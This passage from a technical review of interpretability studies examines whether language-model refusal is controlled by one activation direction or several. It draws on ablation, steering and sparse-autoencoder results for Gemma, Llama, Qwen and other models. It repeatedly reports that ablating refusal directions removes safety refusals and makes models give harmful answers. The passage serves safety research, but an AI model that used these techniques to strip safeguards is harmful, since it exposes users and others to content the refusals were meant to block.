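| OLMo-3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | About 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo-3, enlarging the subspace from 3 to 16 directions raised its share of the effect on judgement from 0.46 to 0.66 but left its share of the effect on refusal at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harmfulness and not on most other moral content. Llama's refusals depend on a much broader range of moral content, and he considers the Qwen result inconclusive. He has only correlations for GPT-OSS, the fourth model in the study.

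The data don't fully support the conclusion about OLMo-3. The single harmfulness direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what distinguishes the refused request from its harmless counterpart remains unidentified. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. There was also little refusal to explain, because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded set.

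Removing the refusal direction tests more directly whether refusal and moral judgement are separate. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo-3 and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy on moral questions stayed within the range for random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on moral questions dropped from 75% to 60.4%, compared with about 74.7% for random directions of equal size. Refusal and moral judgement therefore look separable in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 7B but entangled in Llama 3.1 8B.

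### Harm detected mid-network, refusal written late

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used different contrasts to find the harmfulness and refusal directions in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. For the harmfulness direction, they compared activations at the end of harmful prompts with those at the end of matched harmless ones. For the refusal direction, they compared activations from runs in which the model refused with those from runs in which it complied, at the point where it gives its verdict.

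The cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of at most 0.10 at each of the model's 19 layers. In layer 11, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 across individual languages. The difference between refused and answered runs along the harmfulness direction was largest in layer 9, at 0.95 standard deviations. The overall difference between them kept growing, from a length of 2.2 in layer 4 to 13.7 in layer 11 and 81.7 in the last layer. Part of this growth may occur because activations generally get longer with depth, particularly in the last layer, where Kompella and Mahajan report unusually long activations.

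They then added the harmfulness direction in layer 10. When they added it for a single pass through the model, refusal words became more likely in that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of equal length produced refusals in about 13% of cases. The effect was strongest in layers 5 to 10 and fell sharply after layers 11 and 12, which suggests that whether the model refuses is determined around those layers.

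Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse in at most one of five trials. This suggests that it isn't a refusal direction by the usual definition, though five trials are too few to be sure. The vector may only encode a decision the model has already computed. If so, its right angle to the harmfulness direction is weak evidence that the model has two separate controls.

The evidence that the model writes refusal in its late layers comes from tracing which parts of the network raise the probability of refusal words. In the last layer, the experts raised it strongly and attention lowered it almost as much. Halving the output of that layer's attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar late increase in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. They treat the 90-degree angle between the directions as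 specific to the model, and they didn't test the role of repeated generation in Qwen.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) argues more confidently that the two processes are separate. It disabled the attention components it had identified as necessary for refusal, then added a harm-recognition vector at up to 20 times its basic strength, and refusal didn't return. But the same would happen if those components carried the harm signal to the refusal decision, since disabling them would cut the connection. The experiment therefore can't distinguish independent processes from successive steps in one process.

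### Which "refusal directions" may represent harmfulness?

Researchers use the names "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" for nearly the same vector. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calls the standard harmful-minus-harmless vector a harmfulness direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average for 450 everyday instructions from the average for 450 harmful prompts and calls the result a refusal direction.

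Selecting prompts by the model's response doesn't separate refusal from harmfulness if the two groups still differ in harmfulness. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) keeps only the harmful prompts that its reasoning model refuses, but compares them with harmless ones. Maskey and colleagues choose the layer where refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones are furthest apart, a criterion that a direction can meet by tracking either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues' vector has the same problem. They found that base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones along it, which suggests that it partly represents harmfulness.

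If Zhao and colleagues are right, vectors from the template tokens should mostly represent refusal, which would support much of this work. One of their own experiments complicates this. They fine-tuned a model until it answered harmful requests, then subtracted the template-token average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The model had answered both groups, yet adding the resulting vector made it refuse harmless requests. The vector may represent harmfulness, or a refusal signal that was too weak to affect the model's original replies.

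Vectors labelled as refusal directions are most likely to represent harmfulness instead if they come from the request itself or from contrasts that rarely change the reply. The word-pair vectors of Zhang and colleagues come from such contrasts, because in at least three of their models the harmful word probably didn't change the kind of reply for most pairs. It is still unclear what the standard template-token vector represents.

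### Two concepts are not two dimensions of refusal

Refusal can be a single direction even if the model represents harmfulness along a separate one. Suppose an early layer computes harmfulness, a later layer copies it onto an orthogonal refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the activation along that refusal direction is large enough. Adding either direction before the copying step causes refusal. Ablating the harmfulness direction before that step, or the refusal direction after it, stops refusal. A search for vectors with these effects could find both and so suggest a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the decision depends only on the activation along the refusal direction.

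Testing for representational independence is one way to tell the difference. If ablating harmfulness early also weakens the refusal direction later, the two fail the test. The nearly independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B passed an approximate version of it, so a simple chain from harm to refusal doesn't readily explain them. Nobody has shown that the harmfulness direction is among them. Zhao and colleagues subtracted that direction only in their reversed-answer task and don't report whether ablating it stops ordinary refusals.

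Harmfulness may have more dimensions than refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of several categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the reversed-answer task, they subtracted different harmfulness directions from prompts in this category. The model answered "No" in 100% of cases with the category's own direction, 52% with the average over all categories and 32% with the direction for political campaigning. It also answered "No" in 100% of cases with the direction for adult content, so the categories partly overlap.

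This pattern fits the traces that Pan and colleagues found, in which several features of a request feed into one dominant direction. It also means that a study can find more dimensions just by including more kinds of harm. Counting the dimensions of refusal itself requires prompts on which harmfulness stays fixed while the model's response varies. Another way to separate refusal from harmfulness is to study refusals unrelated to harm, such as those that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines for requests beyond a model's abilities.

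## Different reasons for refusing: distinct directions with a shared effect

A chat model can also decline a request for reasons unrelated to harm. A model that handles only text can't transcribe an audio recording, for example, and no model can correct "this sentence" if the user forgets to include it. If each reason had its own direction, refusal would span several dimensions even if all safety refusals shared one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for different reasons and found that they differ but have nearly the same effect when added to activations. The paper's ablation results are harder to interpret because some of its tables contradict its text.

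### Eleven sets of prompts

The researchers took 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. For each set, they computed a difference in means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

| Reason for refusing | Prompt sets |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General safety, safety concerns, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice |
| Limits on what the model can do | Unsupported requests (such as transcribing audio), humanizing requests (which treat the model as a person) |
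| Missing information | Incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
| Over-refusal | XSTest |

The last label is misleading. According to the appendix, the XSTest direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, so it isn't a direction for over-refusal. The researchers did compute a true over-refusal direction in Gemma, by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Its cosine with the usual direction, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, was only about 0.1, possibly because much of the usual direction represents harmfulness.

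The researchers describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for pairs of the 11 directions. They publish the full set of cosines only for Gemma, where 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The lowest is −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, and the highest is 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The safety directions form one cluster, and the directions for missing information and limits on the model form another. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

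The cosines are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for two categories and for the harmless prompts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have nothing in common. Subtracting the harmless average from each category gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the cosine between these is 0.5. A cosine of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

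### Adding a direction changes how the model refuses

The researchers tested the directions on 200 prompts, half that warranted a refusal and half that were harmless. They chose the prompts so that each model, without intervention, refused half of each group. At the main strength, adding any direction to Gemma raised refusal to at least 92% and over-refusal to at least 93%. In Llama, the lowest rates were 65% and 70%. In Qwen, ten directions raised both rates to at least 90%, but the direction for incomplete requests left them at 50% and 47%.

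The directions did change the wording of refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model with the humanizing direction added replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. To measure this effect, the researchers added each direction while the model responded to 25 harmful prompts that it refused even without an added direction, and a judge model classified the reason in each reply. The table gives the most common result for the four directions unrelated to safety.

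| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Limits of the model, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported | Limits of the model, 100% | Missing information, 40% | Limits of the model, 84% |
| Indeterminate | Limits of the model, 92% | Safety, 48% | Limits of the model, 80% |
| Incomplete | Missing information, 76% | Missing information, 60% | No refusal, 60% |

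With the other seven directions, safety was the most common reason in all three models. The change of reason is therefore clear in Gemma and much weaker in Llama. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests stopped most of these refusals, so it doesn't control refusal the way the others do.

The prompt sets also differ in topic, which might explain the change in wording. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic, and built new directions from them. One direction came from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities. Adding it raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five tests, the number of refusals with the intended reason changed by between −3 and +7. The researchers compared these results with the unsteered model, not with results from directions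 built from the original prompts, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

### Could strong steering hide differences?

If a model refuses nearly everything, any two directions will seem to have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge this and also report results at lower strengths. At 60% of the main strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. With either direction, Gemma still refused at least 94% of the prompts that warranted refusal.

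Much of this difference may be due to potency. At 30% of the main strength, the crime direction led to 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal. The indeterminate direction needed twice that strength to reach similar rates, 98% and 71%. This supports the claim that the directions share one trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. However, refusal was already at least 89% at the weakest strength, which left little room for differences to appear.

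Weaker steering in Llama avoids this ceiling. The crime direction raised refusal from 44% to 60%, while the direction for incomplete requests raised it only to 46%. Over-refusal rose by 5 and 4 points respectively, so the crime direction seems more selective. But the accuracy figures in the same table are inconsistent with these rates, so this is weak evidence. Strong steering may well hide real differences between the directions, and the published sweeps are not enough to determine how large those differences are.

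### Ablating one category's direction

The researchers also ablated each direction and counted how many refused prompts from all 11 sets the model then answered. The table gives the percentages from the main text.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Safety concerns | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
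| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Humanizing | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Incomplete | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Indeterminate | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The researchers conclude that a direction from one category transfers poorly to others, while a mixture captures what they all share. Simple geometry shows how this could happen. The unit vectors r = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine of 0.5. Ablating r from v leaves (0, 0.87), or 87% of v's length. The average of r and v, rescaled to length 1, is (0.87, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.87 with each. Ablating this average from either vector leaves √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, or half its length.

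Suppose one category of requests shifts activations by r and another by v, where r and v are unit vectors 60° apart, and the model refuses if more than 60% of the shift remains after ablation. Ablating r then stops refusals only in the first category, while ablating the average direction stops them in both. If refusal depends on the component along the average, the example also explains why adding either vector causes refusal. Adding r or v raises that component by 0.87, nearly as much as adding a unit vector along the average.

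The advantage of averaging shrinks with more categories. For 11 unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, ablating the average leaves 67% of each, while ablating another category's direction leaves 87%. This gap is much smaller than with two categories.

This geometry can't explain the Gemma results, which involve more than poor transfer between categories. Ablating a direction removes its own shift completely, so it should at least stop refusals in that direction's category. But ablating the advice direction stopped none of Gemma's 227 refusals, even though the test included prompts from the advice set. The same was true of the direction for incomplete requests.

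Gemma's cosines imply that the direction for safety concerns has a cosine of 0.96 with the equally weighted average of all 11 directions, so ablating either should have a similar effect. But ablating the safety direction stopped 0.4% of refusals, while ablating the vector supposed to be a mixture of the directions stopped 81.1%. Something other than averaging must account for most of that gap. One possible cause is the choice of harmless prompts, since the vectors in the last row used a different set from those in the other rows.

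### What the appendices show

Judging by the appendices, the last row of the table appears to be mislabeled. Its figure for Qwen matches the result for a direction built only from WildGuard, the benchmark that also supplied the general safety set. Its figures for Llama and Gemma match the best results from five directions built from short questions that a model had refused crisply. Directions that drew equally on all 11 sets stopped far fewer refusals, averaging 35.0% in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma.

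The Qwen figures also weaken the case that mixing categories is what matters. Two directions from the same benchmark stopped 12.5% and 87.1% of refusals. The XSTest direction, also from a single benchmark, stopped 73.5% according to the main text and 91.8% according to the appendix.

The appendix describes Llama's test prompts as ones that a Qwen model refused, so Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention. That could explain why every direction seemed to stop at least 14% of Llama's refusals.

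The researchers also write that ablating the safety direction nearly ends safety refusals. They can't mean the general safety direction, since ablating it stopped at most 14.1% of refusals. An appendix table supports the claim for a direction labeled only "safety-derived". In Gemma, ablating it reduced refusal from 100% to between 0 and 15% on the six safety sets, but only to between 34% and 45% on the four sets unrelated to safety.

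The researchers add that over-refusal fell to nearly zero. This result means little, because the harmless prompts in the test were ones Gemma had answered before the ablation.

The best direction in the last row shows a similar pattern in Gemma. Ablating it stopped 96.9% of refusals on the safety and XSTest prompts but only 40.6% on the others. The researchers take the remaining refusals as evidence of further directions, but this evidence is weak because ablation can't give a model missing information or the ability to hear audio. Even a model with no refusal mechanism would have to ask what "this" refers to, and the study's classifier often counts such a question as a refusal.

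### Shared features in different proportions

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. These networks express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which has 16,384 entries in Gemma. Every feature has a fixed direction and, for each prompt, a strength that is usually zero. In their explanation, all refusals share a core set of features, and each category adds some of its own.

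Two refusal directions can differ just because they weight the same features differently. If two features lie at right angles, the direction for one refusal category might combine them in a ratio of 3 to 1, and the direction for another in a ratio of 1 to 3. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but adding either one strengthens both features.

For each prompt set, the researchers measured how often each feature was active just before the reply began. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then averaged the directions of the top ten features and added the result to the activations. In Gemma, this raised refusal to 71–100% and over-refusal to 65–100%.

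Random features had a much weaker effect that didn't rise steadily with the dose, so the choice of features matters. However, features that are more active on refused prompts probably point in roughly the same direction as the difference in means. Their effect is therefore not independent evidence of a shared core.

The features were less effective in Llama. Those from the crime set made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. A direction that represents refusal should not make the model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

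The main evidence for the shared core is the overlap among the top 1,000 features for each of the 11 sets. In each of three Gemma layers, 878 to 893 features were in the top 1,000 for every set. By these counts, the core is about three times the size of the tail, which has 280 to 350 features, although the researchers describe a small core and a longer tail.

The long lists may also exaggerate the overlap. The autoencoder uses few features for any one activation, so there may not be 1,000 features that distinguish refused from answered prompts. Features that were never active would then fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear on every list. In one layer, incomplete requests and XSTest share 849 of their top 1,000 features even though their directions have a cosine of −0.06. The paper includes no comparison with unrelated sets of prompts, which would show how much overlap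 to expect without a shared refusal core.

The researchers also had GPT-4 label each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 linked one feature to harmful public messages when given examples from all the data, but to unsupported formats when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may have several roles, as the researchers suggest, or the labels may mostly reflect the examples GPT-4 was given.

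### Not knowing and not being allowed

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more closely for differences between prompts. They built 213 groups of four prompts with the same topic and format. In each group, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks about a real but sensitive target. The other two are close variants that a model can answer. They kept only groups in which all six models they tested refused the first two prompts and answered the others. Three were standard chat models, and the other three were versions that Son and colleagues had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

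The direction for each kind of refusal is the average activation on the refused prompts minus the average on the answerable variants. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Each direction has its own comparison prompts, so this is better evidence of a shared signal than the cosines between the 11 directions. However, the two sets of prompts are similar, which may raise the cosine somewhat.

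Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part along the average of the two and a part at right angles to it. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the other part 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no information beyond the cosine c between the two directions, because they equal √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2). Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71, so a large shared part doesn't in itself show a common mechanism.

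They also trained probes to separate refused from answered prompts. Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 81% to 86% accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. The knowledge probes may instead have learned to detect fictional names, which separate the knowledge prompts well but don't help classify the safety prompts.

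The two kinds of refusal differed much more in the last few layers. There, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely, while the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

Steering partly supported this. Adding either direction generally increased refusal of the answerable prompts, though much less in the trained Gemma than in the trained Llama. In the example replies, adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the stated reason, which fits the changes in wording in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. But Son and colleagues didn't ablate the shared direction, so it's unclear whether both kinds of refusal depend on it.

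### When ablation increases refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found that ablating the representation of one category of refusal can strengthen refusal. If the categories shared a single control, ablating any one should weaken refusal in all of them. They gave the model 100 requests in each of five categories, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each category, they applied centred SVD to the differences in activation between the two versions and kept the top two directions as its subspace.

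They then ablated one category's subspace at a time and measured how the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY" changed for all five categories. The table gives the range of changes across the five categories. Positive numbers mean stronger refusal, and a change of +3.8 multiplies the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by about 45.

| Subspace ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
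|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −8.7 to −6.7 | −3.4 to −1.3 | −16.2 to −14.7 |
| Deceptive or malicious | −7.9 to −7.0 | −5.1 to −2.4 | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| Harmful | −0.5 to −0.2 | −4.9 to −2.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Sexual content | +0.3 to +1.3 | −5.0 to −1.4 | −17.7 to −16.2 |
| Copyright | +2.9 to +3.8 | −2.8 to −1.9 | −1.6 to −1.5 |

In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of ablation depends far more on which subspace is ablated than on the category of the request. For example, ablating Gemma's copyright subspace strengthens refusal of every category by a similar amount. This suggests that the subspaces act on a shared decision rather than on separate decisions for each category. Only Gemma showed increases in this test. It also showed smaller increases on a second collection of harmful prompts, where ablating four of eight subspaces strengthened refusal in every category.

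Sharma and colleagues suggest that the copyright and sexual-content subspaces help Gemma distinguish forbidden requests from borderline ones, and that the model becomes more cautious without them. But they tested only requests that should trigger refusal, so their results can't show whether the model lost this ability.

A direction that lowers refusal by a constant amount would explain the increases more simply. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of two coordinates, and the second is about −1 on every prompt. A harmful prompt at (2, −1) has a sum of 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero by ablation raises the sum to 2, so the model refuses more strongly even though this coordinate carries no information about the request. Centring makes this more likely because it removes the average difference before SVD computes the directions.

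The subspaces may not be specific to their categories either. Sharma and colleagues removed directions closely tied to the decision, then measured the overlap between subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). When they resampled the prompts for a category in Mistral, the new subspace had an average overlap of 0.33 with the original, only slightly more than the average of 0.31 between different categories. The corresponding figures were 0.40 and 0.31 in Gemma, and 0.69 and 0.54 in Llama.

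Ablating random subspaces of the same size had 147 to 319 times less effect. This control is easy to pass, though, because a random two-dimensional subspace contains only about 0.06% of an activation's squared length in Gemma. Researchers could test whether refusal rises because zeroing the components shifts activations by a constant amount. They would use the affine version of ablation, which sets the components to their harmless average instead of zero. If refusal no longer rose, the copyright subspace would not be a separate mechanism that holds refusal back.

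## Does a subspace control refusal better than one vector?

Calling refusal multi-dimensional can mean at least four things, only one of which conflicts with the view that a single vector is enough to control refusal. Two studies from 2026 tested whether one vector is enough by ablating increasingly large subspaces, and their results seem to disagree. In one, a single direction controlled refusal of harmful requests about as well as larger subspaces did. In the other, ablating the mean vector made Qwen3 8B give harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests, while ablating five directions raised the figure to 73%.

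### Four claims about dimension

| Claim | What a study has to show | Does it conflict with one vector being enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The differences between harmful and harmless activations don't all lie along one line | No |
| Alternatives | Several directions each induce refusal when added and stop it when ablated | No |
| Independence | Ablating one of these directions doesn't change how strongly activations express the others | No |
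| Need | Several directions together achieve what no single direction can | Yes |

Labunets's matrix of activation differences will almost always have rank above one. It has rank one only if every prompt shifts activations along the same line. Prompts vary in topic and length, which prevents this even if the model doesn't use topic or length to decide whether to refuse.

The refusal cones are good evidence for alternatives to the mean direction, but the threshold example showed that such cones can exist even when one direction is enough. The 11 category directions are weaker evidence because ablating several of them had little effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes its interventions as tests of "representational relevance", not causal mediation.

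Independent directions meet a stricter condition than alternative directions, but ablating either of two independent directions may still stop a model from refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions in Gemma 2 2B that were each weaker than the mean vector but stronger together. This hints that controlling refusal takes more than one direction, but doesn't establish it.

A simple example shows how controlling refusal could require more than one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two activation coordinates exceeds 0.5, and two harmful prompts have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). Ablating a unit direction (a, b) leaves the first prompt's first coordinate at 2b² and the second prompt's second coordinate at 2a². Since a² + b² = 1, at least one of these is 1 or more, so ablating a single direction can't stop both refusals, but ablating both axes can.

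The claim that controlling refusal requires a subspace is much harder to prove than to disprove, because it is about every possible single vector. One vector that works as well as any subspace would disprove it, but a vector that fails doesn't prove it, because another vector might work better.

### Adding a subspace means adding one vector

In the same model, inducing refusal takes only one direction, because adding (1, 0) to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) is enough. This holds more generally. When an experimenter adds fixed multiples of several directions, the result is

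x' = x + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ,

and the added terms sum to a single vector. Whatever a subspace achieves by addition, with the same coefficients for every prompt, some single vector achieves too. Ablation is different because the amount it removes depends on the activation. In the example, ablating both axes removes (2, 0) from one prompt and (0, 2) from the other. Tests of need therefore have to use ablation, or addition with coefficients that change from prompt to prompt.

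Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, use addition to compare a refusal direction with a refusal subspace. They studied over-refusal caused by emotional language. Putting a first-person statement of feeling before a harmless request raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. They trained a probe, with direction w, to separate refusal from compliance, and defined the subspace as the span of the 32 sparse autoencoder feature directions closest to w. In their causal test, however, they projected w onto the subspace, rescaled the result to length 1, and used it as a single vector.

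The table gives the share of harmless, unemotional requests that each model refused when they pushed activations towards refusal or away from it.

| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B, towards | Llama 3.1 8B, away | Qwen3 8B, towards | Qwen3 8B, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Random direction | 15.6% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Probe direction | 24.0% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
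| Vector from a random subspace | 17.7% | 11.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Vector from the refusal subspace | 32.8% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 3.1% |

The projected vector beats the probe direction in both models, but both are single vectors, so this doesn't test whether a subspace works better than one vector. The probe direction is also a weak baseline, since in Qwen3 8B it did no better than a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe-like directions steer less well than the difference in means, so the projection may just correct some of the probe's flaws.

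To reduce over-refusal, Miao and colleagues averaged how much the emotional statement changed each of the 32 features, converted the averages into one vector and subtracted a multiple of it. Refusals of emotional but harmless requests fell to 7.3% in both models. In Llama, a single refusal direction at matched strength lowered them only to 17.2%. This is evidence that emotional language moves activations in a different direction from the one that separates refused requests from answered ones. It doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that one global direction can't capture the emotional shift.

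Restricting the vector to the 32 features did, however, preserve accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Without this restriction, refusals in Llama fell to 1.6%, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 24.1%. With it, accuracy was 60.3%. Restricting the search to a subspace can therefore help find a less damaging vector, even if one vector is enough to control refusal.

### Steering dimensionality

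The question of how many directions control requires gets a formal definition from Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions t with which a subspace can reliably induce and suppress it. If S(k) is the success rate with k dimensions, two conditions should hold for both addition and ablation:

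- S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t, so control doesn't get worse as the subspace grows.
- S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k from t upwards, so further dimensions bring little or nothing.

Addition counts as a success only if the reply is a coherent refusal, and ablation only if the reply is coherent and does not refuse. A larger subspace therefore does not score higher by turning refusals into incoherent text.

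Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built the subspaces from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, using SVD, PCA and k-means clustering. With one cluster, k-means gives the ordinary mean vector. They then added directions to activations on 50 harmless prompts, ablated directions on 50 harmful ones, and sampled three replies to each prompt.

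One direction was enough to control refusal in both Qwen and Llama. Adding it induced refusal nearly as well as any larger subspace, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests. PCA, SVD and k-means all produced effective directions in Qwen, but only SVD and k-means did in Llama. PCA may have failed there because centring can remove the shift that all harmful prompts share.

The ablation result bears on whether controlling refusal requires more than one direction. It strongly supports the one-direction view, which requires only a single successful vector, but it doesn't rule out gains from additional directions. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to damage coherence, which lowered the success rate and could hide any gain from a third direction. Only the comparison between one and two dimensions avoids this problem in that model. With 50 prompts and a true success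 rate of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points if the three replies to a prompt always agree, and over two points if they are independent, so the experiment could miss a gain of a few points from a second direction.

### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They instructed the models to refuse every request, however harmless, and looked for directions that control this behaviour. They had another model, Gemma 4 31B, write 200 harmless queries. For each query, they paired a refusal with a helpful reply and took the difference in activations at the end of the two texts.

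Even five dimensions didn't give reliable control of this kind of refusal. In Llama, the gains largely stopped after three k-means directions, and ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because five other directions, or even a single one, might work where these five failed. The directions come from the end of finished replies, so they may represent the presence of a refusal in the text rather than the decision to write one. The instruction also stays in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it, so ablating a direction in some layers may leave the model other ways to follow it.

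Wang and colleagues also ablated the safety direction under two different instructions. Ablation still stopped refusals when they instructed the model to decline harmful requests, but it had little effect when they instructed the model to refuse everything.

This result is expected if the safety direction represents whether a request is harmful. Without that information, a model can't apply an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but it can still apply an instruction to refuse all requests. If the direction were the final step of every refusal, ablating it should have stopped both kinds. The result fits the suspicion that the usual harmful-minus-harmless vector partly represents harmfulness. It also means that one-dimensional control here covers only refusals that depend on harm, not refusal in general.

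### Directions along which a predictor changes fastest

The best evidence for need comes from *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, by Thomas Winninger. His method, an adaptation of the recursive feature machine, extracts several directions in seconds on a laptop, whereas the gradient search for a cone takes hours. It starts by fitting a predictor f that scores an activation as harmful or harmless according to its similarity to labelled examples. The similarity between activations u and v is

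K(u, v) = exp(−√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)) / L),

where L is a constant and the matrix M sets how much a difference along each direction counts. At each example, the method then calculates the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction where the prediction changes fastest. It averages these gradients into a new matrix,

M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ,

and repeats the process with the new M. The final directions are the leading eigenvectors of M, those along which the prediction changes most rapidly on average.

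Suppose the gradients at two examples are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The average of their outer products has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first axis gets four times the weight of the second. A linear predictor would yield only one direction because its gradient is the same everywhere. The method finds more than one only if the predictor is nonlinear, so Winninger starts M from a linear probe's direction combined with the main directions of variance in the activations.

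The method finds directions that help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones without using the model's replies, so each direction still needs a causal test. The choice of prompts also makes the method more likely to find several directions. Winninger used 720 pairs of similar requests, such as one about stealing credit card information and one about securing it, in a mix of English, French, Chinese and Japanese. He mixed languages because English prompts alone were too easy to separate, and he notes that the mix produces activations that span a larger subspace.

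### One, three and five directions

Winninger compared his kernel directions with the mean vector, the directions of a refusal cone and a set of topic vectors. To get the topic vectors, he clustered harmful prompts by subject, took a mean vector for each cluster and kept the vectors least aligned with one another. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information. Cells with three numbers show the results of ablating one, three and five directions.

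| Model | No ablation | Mean vector | Cone directions | Topic vectors | Kernel directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 62 / 74 / 74 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 75 / 79 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
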